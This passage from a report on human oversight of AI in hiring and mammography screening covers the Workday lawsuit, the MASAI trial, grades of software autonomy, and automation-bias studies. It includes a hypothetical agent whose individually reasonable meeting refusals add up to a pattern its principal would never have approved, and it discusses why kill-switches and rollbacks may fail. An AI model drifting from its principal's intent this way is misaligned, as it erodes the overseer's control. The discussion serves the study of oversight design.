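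Having people do more of the process would not necessarily make it fairer. The video interviews gave a lot of weight to how people looked and spoke. The tool removed many of those cues by translating each answer into a standard form and scoring it separately. In its own tests, the vendor found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models. The researchers examined a plan, so they could not observe how recruiters would behave with the tool or whether the municipality would hire better people.

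The vendor said the tool would support recruiters, who would make the decisions themselves. Brännström and colleagues argue that this does not fully free a vendor from responsibility when it supplies the information recruiters use to decide. An American court is now considering a similar argument.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's platform and been rejected every time. *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, in the Financial Express, reports that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had looked at his application. The hour proves little by itself, since software can also send a recruiter's decision overnight.

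The case could affect many people. Workday processed almost one million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, although not every employer on the platform uses its AI features.

The applicants rely on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. They must identify the practice, show the disadvantage and prove that the practice caused it. Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

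#### The vendor as the employers' agent

Mobley sued the company that supplied the software, not the employers that rejected him, so he had to explain why discrimination law should apply to Workday. He first argued that it acted as an employment agency. Lin rejected this in July 2024 because, as the law firm Seyfarth explains, the complaint didn't support the claim that Workday itself recruited or solicited candidates for employers.

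The judge let Mobley proceed on a second theory, that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, she found he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. An employer cannot avoid liability by delegating that task, and the company that takes it on can be liable too.

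Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that is "participating in the decision-making process". On that reasoning, a filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably wouldn't make its vendor an agent, but a tool that rates how well an applicant's skills suit a job might. The employer keeps formal authority in both cases, but under the agent theory the vendor would be liable if it held some of the effective authority.

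#### The collective and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people over forty can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies the lenient test used at this stage, which depends mostly on whether the allegations are plausible.

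Workday had argued that it didn't recommend or screen out anyone, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that the claim didn't depend on the software rejecting applicants automatically. The members allegedly all had to compete on unequal footing, however much weight each employer gave to the labels.

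More than 15,000 people had joined by 7 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In the meantime, Lin had ruled on several other disputes:

- She rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law gives job applicants no protection from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken Workday's side of this question. In July she refused to let the company appeal before the case had finished.
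- On 1 June she ruled that attorney-client privilege covers Workday's bias-testing data, so the company doesn't have to hand it over. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* gives a chronology of this and the other 2026 rulings.
- On 22 June she let claims under California law continue, including those of applicants in other states, because the applicants had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the conduct from its California headquarters.

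None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. In September the applicants asked Lin to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that a court can settle the question for everyone at once because Workday applied common screening logic across its customers.

#### Workday's defence

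In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the larger classes and break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

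Workday also denies that it has one common system. The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch searches past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It adds that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match.

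Workday's best argument may be that many members of the collective never encountered the software they are complaining about. Their declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The ranking can't have put anyone on an unequal footing at an employer that never switched it on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

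Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This argument is less persuasive because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, with and without the features.

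Nobody seems to have made that comparison for age. Workday says that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages, and that the applicants' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. The company also says that its technology assesses only qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for bias. However, a tool can disadvantage people even if it has no data on their age or health. Lin has allowed a claim to proceed about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which may reflect illness. Outsiders cannot check the results of Workday's bias tests while those results remain privileged.

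The argument that every employer decides for itself is harder to judge. A recruiter who reads all 1,000 applications may ignore a "low" label without harming anyone, but the same label can end an application if she reads only the top 50. Workday can therefore reasonably say that its influence varies from employer to employer. The applicants can reply that if the labels are skewed against older people, they do harm wherever recruiters use them, and that this is a question about the software. Lin accepted a version of this argument in 2025, when the standard was low, but she must now examine the evidence under a stricter one.

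Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The applicants have not yet proved that the tools scored most of the people in the collective, that the tools scored older applicants lower, that low scores kept anyone from being hired, or that Workday was the employers' agent. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but the applicants say the cost and complexity would make this unrealistic.

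### Accountability without authority

The people who work with these tools can end up answering for results they did little to produce. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems in their daily work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in a mixed group the study calls management. The researchers asked who issued the important decision, who could challenge it, and who had to explain it or bear the consequences, and they found three roles for the software.

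In healthcare, AI assisted clinicians by flagging abnormalities or suggesting diagnoses, and the clinicians made the decisions and were responsible for them. They mostly wanted help checking the AI's output. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan differed from the images it was trained on.

In finance, the software was an *arbiter*. It approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell the customer. One loan officer recalled two very similar applicants, one approved and the other refused, and could offer the second little more than an apology. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the software had failed to account for these circumstances, but they had few ways to correct the result.

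In the management group, the AI was a *manager* in the sense that staff were expected to follow its output and had to justify departing from it. Most of this group used scheduling or similar systems, and only one participant, a recruiting director, worked in hiring. He said his team usually accepted the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to object, and added, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

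Lee and colleagues call the resulting problem accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority over it has moved to the software. The loan officers are the clearest example. The recruiting director's position is less extreme because his team can still choose someone else, but they only have to argue for their choice when they disagree with the software. He describes a plausible way for a recommendation to become a decision, though one interview can't establish how common this is among recruiters.

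The study also can't separate the effect of a role from the effect of an industry, since each role came mainly from one industry. A hospital could put its software in the manager role, and the Swedish screening trial came close by making recall the default for the highest risk scores. An employer could use a ranking tool as an assistant by having recruiters read every file before they see the scores.

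When such an arrangement fails, the worker can become a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for people who are blamed for an accident although they had limited control over the automated system. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

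Accountability without authority makes a moral crumple zone more likely, but the two are different. The loan officers had to explain refusals every week, even when nothing had gone wrong. They would become a moral crumple zone if the bank blamed them for a faulty lending model.

Elish's idea fits the radiologist better than the recruiter. If a radiologist overrules a correct alert and the patient is harmed, the doctor can be identified and there is a record of what the software found. The mock-jury experiments suggest that jurors would judge the doctor harshly. When a qualified applicant is ranked 400th, neither the applicant nor the recruiter knows that anything has gone wrong. In hiring, therefore, the more common danger may be that nobody takes the blame, because the mistake is never discovered.

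When someone complains, each party can say that another is responsible. Workday says that employers make the decisions. An employer can say that its recruiter chose from the candidates she was shown, and the recruiter can truthfully say that she never rejected the person who is suing. Mobley's agent theory is partly meant to prevent all of them from avoiding responsibility. If it succeeds, vendors will have a stronger reason to check whom their tools exclude.

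### Clinic and hiring compared

The most important difference between the two settings is probably feedback. If a screening programme misses a cancer, the woman may develop symptoms before her next appointment, and the programme can count such cases, as the Swedish trial did. An employer finds out how its new recruit performs but learns nothing about the 70 qualified people whose files it never opened. It can therefore be satisfied with a ranking tool for years without finding out whom the tool excludes.

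Applicants can't easily discover it themselves. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, experts suggest there have been few lawsuits over these tools because many applicants don't know that employers use them. Federal agencies may be less help than before, because an April 2025 executive order directed them to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants can still bring private claims, as Mobley has.

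| | Clinic | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually a licensed clinician. In a few authorised uses, software issues the result | A recruiter or manager chooses whom to hire. Software may settle whom they consider |
| Who sees adverse decisions | Usually a clinician, who has examined the patient or the scan. An insurer's reviewer may barely look at the file before refusing payment | A person sees most rejections after an interview. Possibly nobody sees the earlier ones |
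| Professional duty | The clinician owes the patient a duty of care and can lose her licence | The recruiter works for the employer and needs no licence. Discrimination law protects the applicant |
| Feedback on errors | Some missed diagnoses surface later as illness, though often too late for the patient | Bad hires become obvious. Good applicants whom the employer rejected do not |
| Recourse | A second opinion, a complaint to the regulator or a malpractice claim | A discrimination claim, if the applicant suspects one and can get the evidence. Whether the vendor is also liable remains unsettled |

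## How process autonomy changes what a reviewer can see and stop

A recruiter with a ranked list of 400 applications can open the lowest-ranked one if she has time. If her employer also lets the software search for candidates, write to them and interview them, she may still choose whom to hire, but only from people the software found, using their answers to questions the software asked. The software's process autonomy has grown, although her formal authority is the same.

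### Grading autonomy in hiring and in the clinic

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 works on recruitment software and gives each system separate grades for how much it does, what it may do without approval, and who makes the employment decision.

The automation scope scale describes how much a system does, from A0 to A4. The original scheme covers only recruitment. The clinical column below is an adaptation, not part of that scheme or an established medical classification.

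| Level | What the software does | In hiring | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Extracts or rewrites information | Pulls qualifications out of a CV | Turns a dictated report into a structured one |
| A1 | Predicts or ranks within a fixed set | Ranks the 400 applications | Gives each mammogram in the worklist a risk score |
| A2 | Works through several stages, shows evidence for each criterion and hands over to a person | Filters and ranks applicants, citing the CV for each requirement | Marks suspect regions, compares them with earlier scans and proposes a finding |
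| A3 | Chooses its own next step, such as another search, but takes no consequential action outside | Searches the web for candidates and decides which gaps to look into | Searches a patient's records and decides which earlier tests to retrieve |
| A4 | Contacts people or changes other systems | Invites candidates and interviews them | Sends a recall letter or a prescription |

Up to A2, a reviewer can learn the order of the steps once and know roughly where to look for mistakes. At A3, the software picks each step based on what it has found so far, so two similar applicants may go through different checks.

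What a system is able to do is a separate matter from what its owner allows. Zhao and Wei therefore grade workflow permissions from P0 to P3. For rejections, the four levels would work like this:

- P0, observe: the software reads the applications.
- P1, recommend: it suggests whom to reject.
- P2, prepare: it drafts the rejections and waits for approval.
- P3, execute: it sends them.

An organisation can change the permission without changing the software. Utah's prescription pilot, for example, is at P2 in its first phase and would move to P3 in its second.

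Authority over the employment decision has its own code, because a system can conduct interviews at P3 while a recruiter still decides whom to hire. The codes include recommendation only, human final decision, automated intermediate decisions and automated final decision. None of the 40 works establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision. Medicine has gone further in a few narrow uses, such as the eye-screening software that issues its own result.

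Zhao and Wei chose the 40 works to illustrate the field, and no second person graded them independently, so the scheme is more useful as a vocabulary than as a count of what employers use. One weakness is that "human final" can describe both a recruiter who read every file and one who picked from a shortlist of five, so a reader needs the other two grades to tell them apart.

### Evidence, alternatives and the chance to undo

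Zhao and Wei use a hypothetical search for a senior engineer to show how evidence can change before it reaches a recruiter. Suppose a candidate's CV doesn't mention her right to work in the country. The software should record her eligibility as unknown. If it records a no, the recruiter sees an ineligible candidate instead of an unanswered question. The software could also turn the employer's preference for multilingual experience into a requirement. In both cases, nothing in the conclusion prompts the recruiter to ask where it came from. Zhao and Wei recommend marking each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown, with the evidence attached.

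Long use of a system can also change the person who checks it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a hypothetical clinician who oversees software that warns of danger in intensive care. Months of working with its predictions have partly shaped what she recognises as a dangerous course of illness. She can still override the software, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of it, and she may share its blind spots. How much long use changes reviewers' judgement in practice is an empirical question.

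Alternatives can also disappear before the reviewer sees the shortlist. Zhao and Wei point out that even a perfect ranker cannot recover a candidate the search never found. If a search finds 80% of the qualified candidates and a filter keeps 90% of those, the shortlist can contain at most 72% of the qualified candidates, however well the software ranks them.

When software ranks a fixed set of applications, the employer can go back and sample the unread ones. An employer that switches to software that searches the open web for candidates loses this check, which was its best way of discovering whom the software overlooks. Zhao and Wei note that nobody can list everyone such a search might have found, so nobody can calculate what share it missed.

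Whether a reviewer can still undo a mistake depends mostly on what the software is permitted to do. A recruiter can re-sort a bad ranking in seconds, but if the software has already sent the rejections, the best applicants may have accepted other jobs by the time she notices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains why two standard safeguards may fail for software that acts over long periods. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions there is none. A kill-switch that certain events trigger requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is hard when the software works in situations nobody planned for. One of the paper's examples is an agent that manages an entire recruitment process, including choosing which tools to assess candidates with and whom to filter out.

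### Six steps and 24 seconds

A system with several steps can be unreliable even if each step is good. Suppose software extracts the facts from a CV, checks the applicant's eligibility, matches skills, estimates experience, scores the result and ranks it. If each of these six steps is right 98% of the time and errors occur independently, the chance that all six are right is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Among 400 applicants, about 46 would be affected by at least one error, and the recruiter sees one score for each of them.

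Treating errors as independent is a simplification, but the result depends on it less than one might think. The share of cases containing an error would be 12% if errors never fell on the same case, and 2% if they always did, for example because a badly scanned CV caused an error at every step. Real systems lie somewhere between. Some errors also don't affect the outcome, such as a wrong graduation year for a job that requires no degree.

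The number of steps matters more as autonomy increases. With the same 98% accuracy per step, a 20-step process would contain an error in about a third of cases. A six-step process would need about 99.7% accuracy per step to limit errors to 2% of cases.

If one reviewer has to check the output for 1,200 cases in an eight-hour day, she has 24 seconds for each case, provided she never takes a break. At the error rate above, about 137 of her cases contain a mistake.

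Whether 24 seconds is enough depends on the task. Radiologists at the German screening sites typically spent less than that on mammograms tagged "normal", but about four times as long when the software raised an alert. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took 146 seconds per case without AI and 149 with it. A recruiter could hardly read a two-page CV in 24 seconds, let alone check it against six processing steps.

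She could instead give most cases 10 seconds and 57 of them five minutes each. This would help a great deal if she knew which cases contained the errors, but 57 cases chosen at random would include, on average, only six or seven of the 137. Software that reliably flagged its own doubtful cases would therefore help her more than a slightly more accurate score.

### MASAI: software assigns the readers

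The software used in the Swedish MASAI trial is the best-tested example of a system that takes over a step before the human decision. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The figures in this table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), except for those in the last three rows, which come from Gommers and colleagues.

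| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

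Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no change in false alarms.

The result for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, is more modest. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%. The trial's limit for an acceptable increase was 20%, so it showed that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

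Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, reporting that most of the additional cancers were invasive and that about half of the additional non-invasive ones were high-grade, which are more likely to progress. The trial's planned outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer.

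#### What the radiologists still controlled

A radiologist read every scan and could recall the woman, ask for new images or refer the case to a meeting of two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* adds that only radiologists with more than two years of breast imaging experience could read scans alone. When the software failed to analyse a scan, which happened 342 times, the programme went back to double reading.

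The software decided, without anyone's approval, that about nine in ten women would have one reader instead of two. In Zhao and Wei's terms, this is an automated intermediate decision followed by a human final one. The remaining reader could ask for a second opinion, but only if something made her hesitate, whereas a routine second reader is most valuable when the first has noticed nothing.

Norwegian data give a rough idea of what that reader contributes. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, using an AI system that also gave scores from 1 to 10. The system scored 69 of them below 10, so the Swedish rule would have sent them to a single reader. For 21 of the 69, only one of the two Norwegian radiologists had flagged the cancer. One of the two, chosen at random for each scan, would have missed about half of those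 21, or about 1% of all 949 cancers. This loss is small compared with the gain that MASAI measured, and it might be smaller still for a radiologist with AI support, which the Norwegian readers didn't have.

Newer software may not send many more of the hardest cases to two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

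MASAI's radiologists saw the risk score from the start, in the worklist and next to the image. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning on the marks. They could therefore form an opinion without seeing the marks, but not without seeing the score. A radiologist who opens a scan with a score of 2 already knows that cancer is unlikely, which may affect how closely she looks.

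The trial didn't measure that effect. The outcomes Lång and colleagues list cover cancers, recalls, workload and cost-effectiveness, but not how often a radiologist changed her mind after seeing the marks or what she would have decided without the score. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the marks from the effect of the triage, because the AI group had both. All the readings took place at one unit with 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, and clinics with less experienced staff may do less well.

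Another arrangement uses AI to add human review rather than reduce it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score then sent the scan to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This saves no first or second readings, but every scan still gets two human readers even if its AI score is low.

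### AI interviews and human hiring decisions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested software that conducts job interviews. They worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test. The software was therefore at A4 and P3 only for the interview.

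Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Because the last two figures are so close, new employees in both groups must have stayed at about the same rate. The additional hires don't seem to have been poor matches, at least by this early measure. Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

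In Jabarian and Henkel's study, recruiters had the same authority in every group, but they made more offers when software had conducted the interview. The AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. Recruiters also gave these interviews higher scores, yet relied more on the standardised test when making decisions. They may have been wary of interviews that no colleague had conducted and given more weight to evidence that didn't depend on the interviewer.

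Recruiters had more control over the decision here than they would in a process where software rejects most applicants before a person reviews them. But a recruiter who evaluates a finished interview is limited to the questions the software asked. If the software moved on before an applicant could explain a gap in her career, the explanation isn't in the recording. The reported outcomes don't show whether recruiters noticed such failures, or how the people they rejected would have performed.

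Both studies compare whole arrangements, and both found that the one with AI did well. Neither tested whether the people downstream would catch known errors planted in the software's work. The results are therefore good evidence for these two ways of dividing the work, but they can't show that the human step would protect anyone if the software got worse.

### Being part of a decision and correcting it

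Baum and Laux classify the people around an AI system by what would happen without them. A person is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent or change them. They compare a constitutive person to a gate and a corrective person to a switch.

A person is in the loop when software acts only if they approve, and on the loop when it acts unless they veto. Baum and Laux see the move from the first to the second as a change in the kind of role the person has, though they point out that it is only one small step on the older ten-level ladder of automation.

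One person can have several roles in the same process. A recruiter's role may be constitutive for invitations, which go out only when she sends them, and corrective for rejections, which go out after 48 hours unless she objects. She may have no role in deciding which files appear at the top of her list. Saying that hiring "has a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying the step.

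Baum and Laux also argue that oversight is a corrective role. A recruiter who has to approve every rejection is part of the process, and she doesn't become its overseer just because it would stop without her.

The recruiter could both give approvals and oversee the process, but these jobs conflict because her approvals keep the process moving and good oversight sometimes means stopping it. Baum and Laux accept that a separate overseer may be infeasible, for instance in a small clinic. As partial remedies, they suggest that someone else review patterns across many decisions and that the system show the recruiter where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

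Corrective work also differs in timing. Anticipatory correction means setting limits before the system runs. Synchronous correction happens before a decision takes effect, even if the decision waits a week, as when an employer holds rejections for a Friday review. Asynchronous correction happens after the decision takes effect and improves only future decisions. An audit in June doesn't help an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected in March unless the employer also reopens her case.

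### Where to put the human check

Requiring approval before each consequential action is the most direct safeguard, but it usually takes the most reviewer time. Zhao and Wei warn of "decorative approval", where a person approves an action without being able to judge it. In their example, the reviewer sees the candidate pool, the filters, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty before she lets the software send an outreach message, which is more than anyone can take in 1,200 times a day.

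An employer that wants to limit the cost of approval has to choose which actions need it. Mistakes among the 392 rejections will go unnoticed unless someone reviews them, while interviews will expose most of the mistakes among the eight invitations. The employer may still be tempted to review the invitations, because there are fewer of them and each leads to an interview that costs money. California's rule for insurers puts the check on adverse decisions instead.

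A reviewer who checks an intermediate step is closer to the source of the error. In the six-step example, catching half of the errors after step three would reduce the share of flawed cases from 11.4% to about 8.6%, while catching half of all errors at the end would reduce it to 5.7%. An early check is therefore worth having only if errors are easier to see there, as they often will be. A recruiter can compare an extracted date with the CV in a few seconds, but she has nothing to compare with a final score of 61. The best place for an early check is probably just before a filter, while the people it would remove are still under consideration.

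Random sampling of cases the system passed over works well in hiring, where qualified applicants are common enough for a sample of 50 unread files to contain a few. It works much less well for mammograms. In the Norwegian data, 3,049 examinations had the lowest AI score. Radiologists had found three of the 26 cancers among them at screening, and the other 23 were interval cancers. A random sample of 50 of these examinations would have had only about a 5% chance of including one of the three that radiologists had found, even though researchers had deliberately added cancers to the data.

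A screening programme learns more from counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, than from checking a sample of cases, but it has to wait two years for the count. An employer has no equivalent count, so it should check a sample. Neither method does much for the person whose case went wrong. Sampling corrects only the few errors it finds, and a cancer is counted only after screening has missed it.

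Limits set in advance add little work per case and apply to every case at any speed. Examples are the Swedish rule that a score of 10 brings a second reader and the Utah rule that the software may not start a new drug. But someone has to think of the right limit beforehand, which is usually manageable for software that follows a fixed sequence and much harder for agents that choose their own steps.

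### Anticipatory oversight of agents

For such agents, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that oversight has to rely much more on limits set in advance. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she approved every reply, but if she only looked at monthly totals, she would notice problems too late and in too little detail.

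Suppose the agent declines some meetings each day, always for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them. The head of the group considers supervising students one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this pattern, but no single refusal would have seemed wrong to her.

Baum and colleagues propose that the reviewer write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to the reviewer. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The handover conditions bring back case-by-case review where she expects to need it, so this anticipatory approach supplements the other kinds of oversight.

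An employer could similarly forbid a recruiting agent to reject anyone because information is missing, tell it to treat career breaks as neutral, and make it stop if the share of older applicants on its shortlists falls too far below their share of the applications. A recruiter who reviewed one rejection at a time could not enforce the last rule.

The proposal also assigns responsibility to someone with real power over the outcome. The person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within her role, even if she did nothing wrong. This means she must explain and justify, though she may turn out to deserve no blame. If the agent ignored a reasonable agenda, its provider must answer as well. This seems fairer than making the loan officers defend refusals they couldn't influence.

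Gardhouse and colleagues' point about kill-switches also applies to handover conditions, because both depend on someone having foreseen the problem. Baum and colleagues don't expect the agenda to be complete and rely on repeated inspection to improve it. That approach is reasonable for a busy inbox, where the head of the group can apologise to her students and change the rule, but it is weaker in a clinic, where the first patients would be harmed by whatever the agenda left out.

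Baum and colleagues also discuss the objection that an agenda and an inspection log can create an illusion of control, with paperwork that satisfies an auditor while the agent carries on as before. They say their framework makes this easier to detect but concede that it doesn't prevent it. Another objection concerns moral luck, meaning that how we judge people depends partly on chance. One manager's agenda may happen to cover the case that arises, while an equally careful colleague's does not. They reply that both managers must answer for what happened, and that only blame depends on whether the gap was excusable.

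The practical conditions are also hard to meet. Someone must have time to read the agent's records regularly, and the people the agent affects need a recognised right to challenge it and the means to do so. A rejected applicant usually doesn't have the records or the money to bring a challenge.

The framework's most serious limitation for hospitals and employers is its scope. Baum and colleagues built it around a single person who supervises one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it applies where several people share the oversight, where agents negotiate with one another, or where the principal is an institution. A hospital is an institution in which many people share responsibility for each patient, and a large employer is similar. The framework is therefore a promising way to think about agents in these settings, but not yet a method that hospitals or employers could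 adopt.

Its technical requirements are also ahead of current practice. The agent must follow the agenda, people must be able to compare its behaviour with the agenda, and revisions must take effect. Baum and colleagues think the record of deployed agents suggests that these conditions are not currently met to any demanding standard. They conclude that deployment of a high-risk agent should wait if effective oversight of it depends on these conditions.

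## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Reviewers who can overrule software may also do so when it is right, so their review improves decisions only if they correct more errors than they introduce. In the best-known experiment on mammograms, even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors they were shown.

### When review reduces errors

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. Let e be the software's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Across all cases she removes a share e·d of errors and adds a share (1 − e)·f, so review lowers the total only if

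e·d > (1 − e)·f

Suppose the software handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, so e is 5%. The reviewer corrects 20 of those errors, so d is 40%. If she also overturns 1% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 9.5 errors on average and the total falls from 50 to 39.5. If she overturns 3%, she adds 28.5 and the total rises to 58.5. The break-even point is about 2.1%.

In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, about 68% are right when f is 1%, and about 41% when f is 3%. A hospital that later learns the correct answers for the cases she overrode can calculate this share without knowing how often the software errs.

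More accurate software leaves a reviewer less room for mistakes. If the software's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer still catches 40% of the errors, she can overturn only about 0.4% of correct outputs before she does more harm than good. A reviewer who improved the results of an older version of a tool could therefore make a newer version's results worse without changing how she works.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If the 20 errors the reviewer corrects are missed cancers and the 28.5 she adds are needless recalls, most screening programmes would want her review even though it raises the total number of errors. A programme should count missed cancers and needless recalls separately and decide how many needless recalls it would accept to find one more cancer.

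### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

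| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is d. The middle column gives f, the share of correct suggestions that the radiologists departed from, which was roughly a fifth. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, the formula gives a final error rate of about 38% for inexperienced radiologists, 36% for moderately experienced ones and 29% for very experienced ones. By this rough calculation, only the very experienced group improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. The calculation is harsh, though, because it counts every wrong category as an error, even when two neighbouring categories would lead to the same next step for the woman.

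Real tools are wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and the effect of this lower error rate on d is hard to predict. Rare errors may be harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Experience protected readers from AI errors more fully in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers, the difference between the groups could be due in large part to the individuals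 in them.

A reviewer can also read an image correctly but still follow the AI when deciding how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainees often assigned the right BI-RADS category anyway, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Comparing only the categories would therefore overestimate how independent these trainees were.

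Deferring too much to AI is not the only mistake human reviewers make. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not reliably improve professional radiologists' diagnoses, while information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as separate evidence, although both judgements were based largely on the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign a case to a radiologist alone or to the software alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

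Reviewers lower d when they give the AI too much weight and raise f when they give it too little. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment seem to have done both, so simply telling reviewers to trust the AI less would be a poor remedy.

### Doctors given faulty advice by a language model

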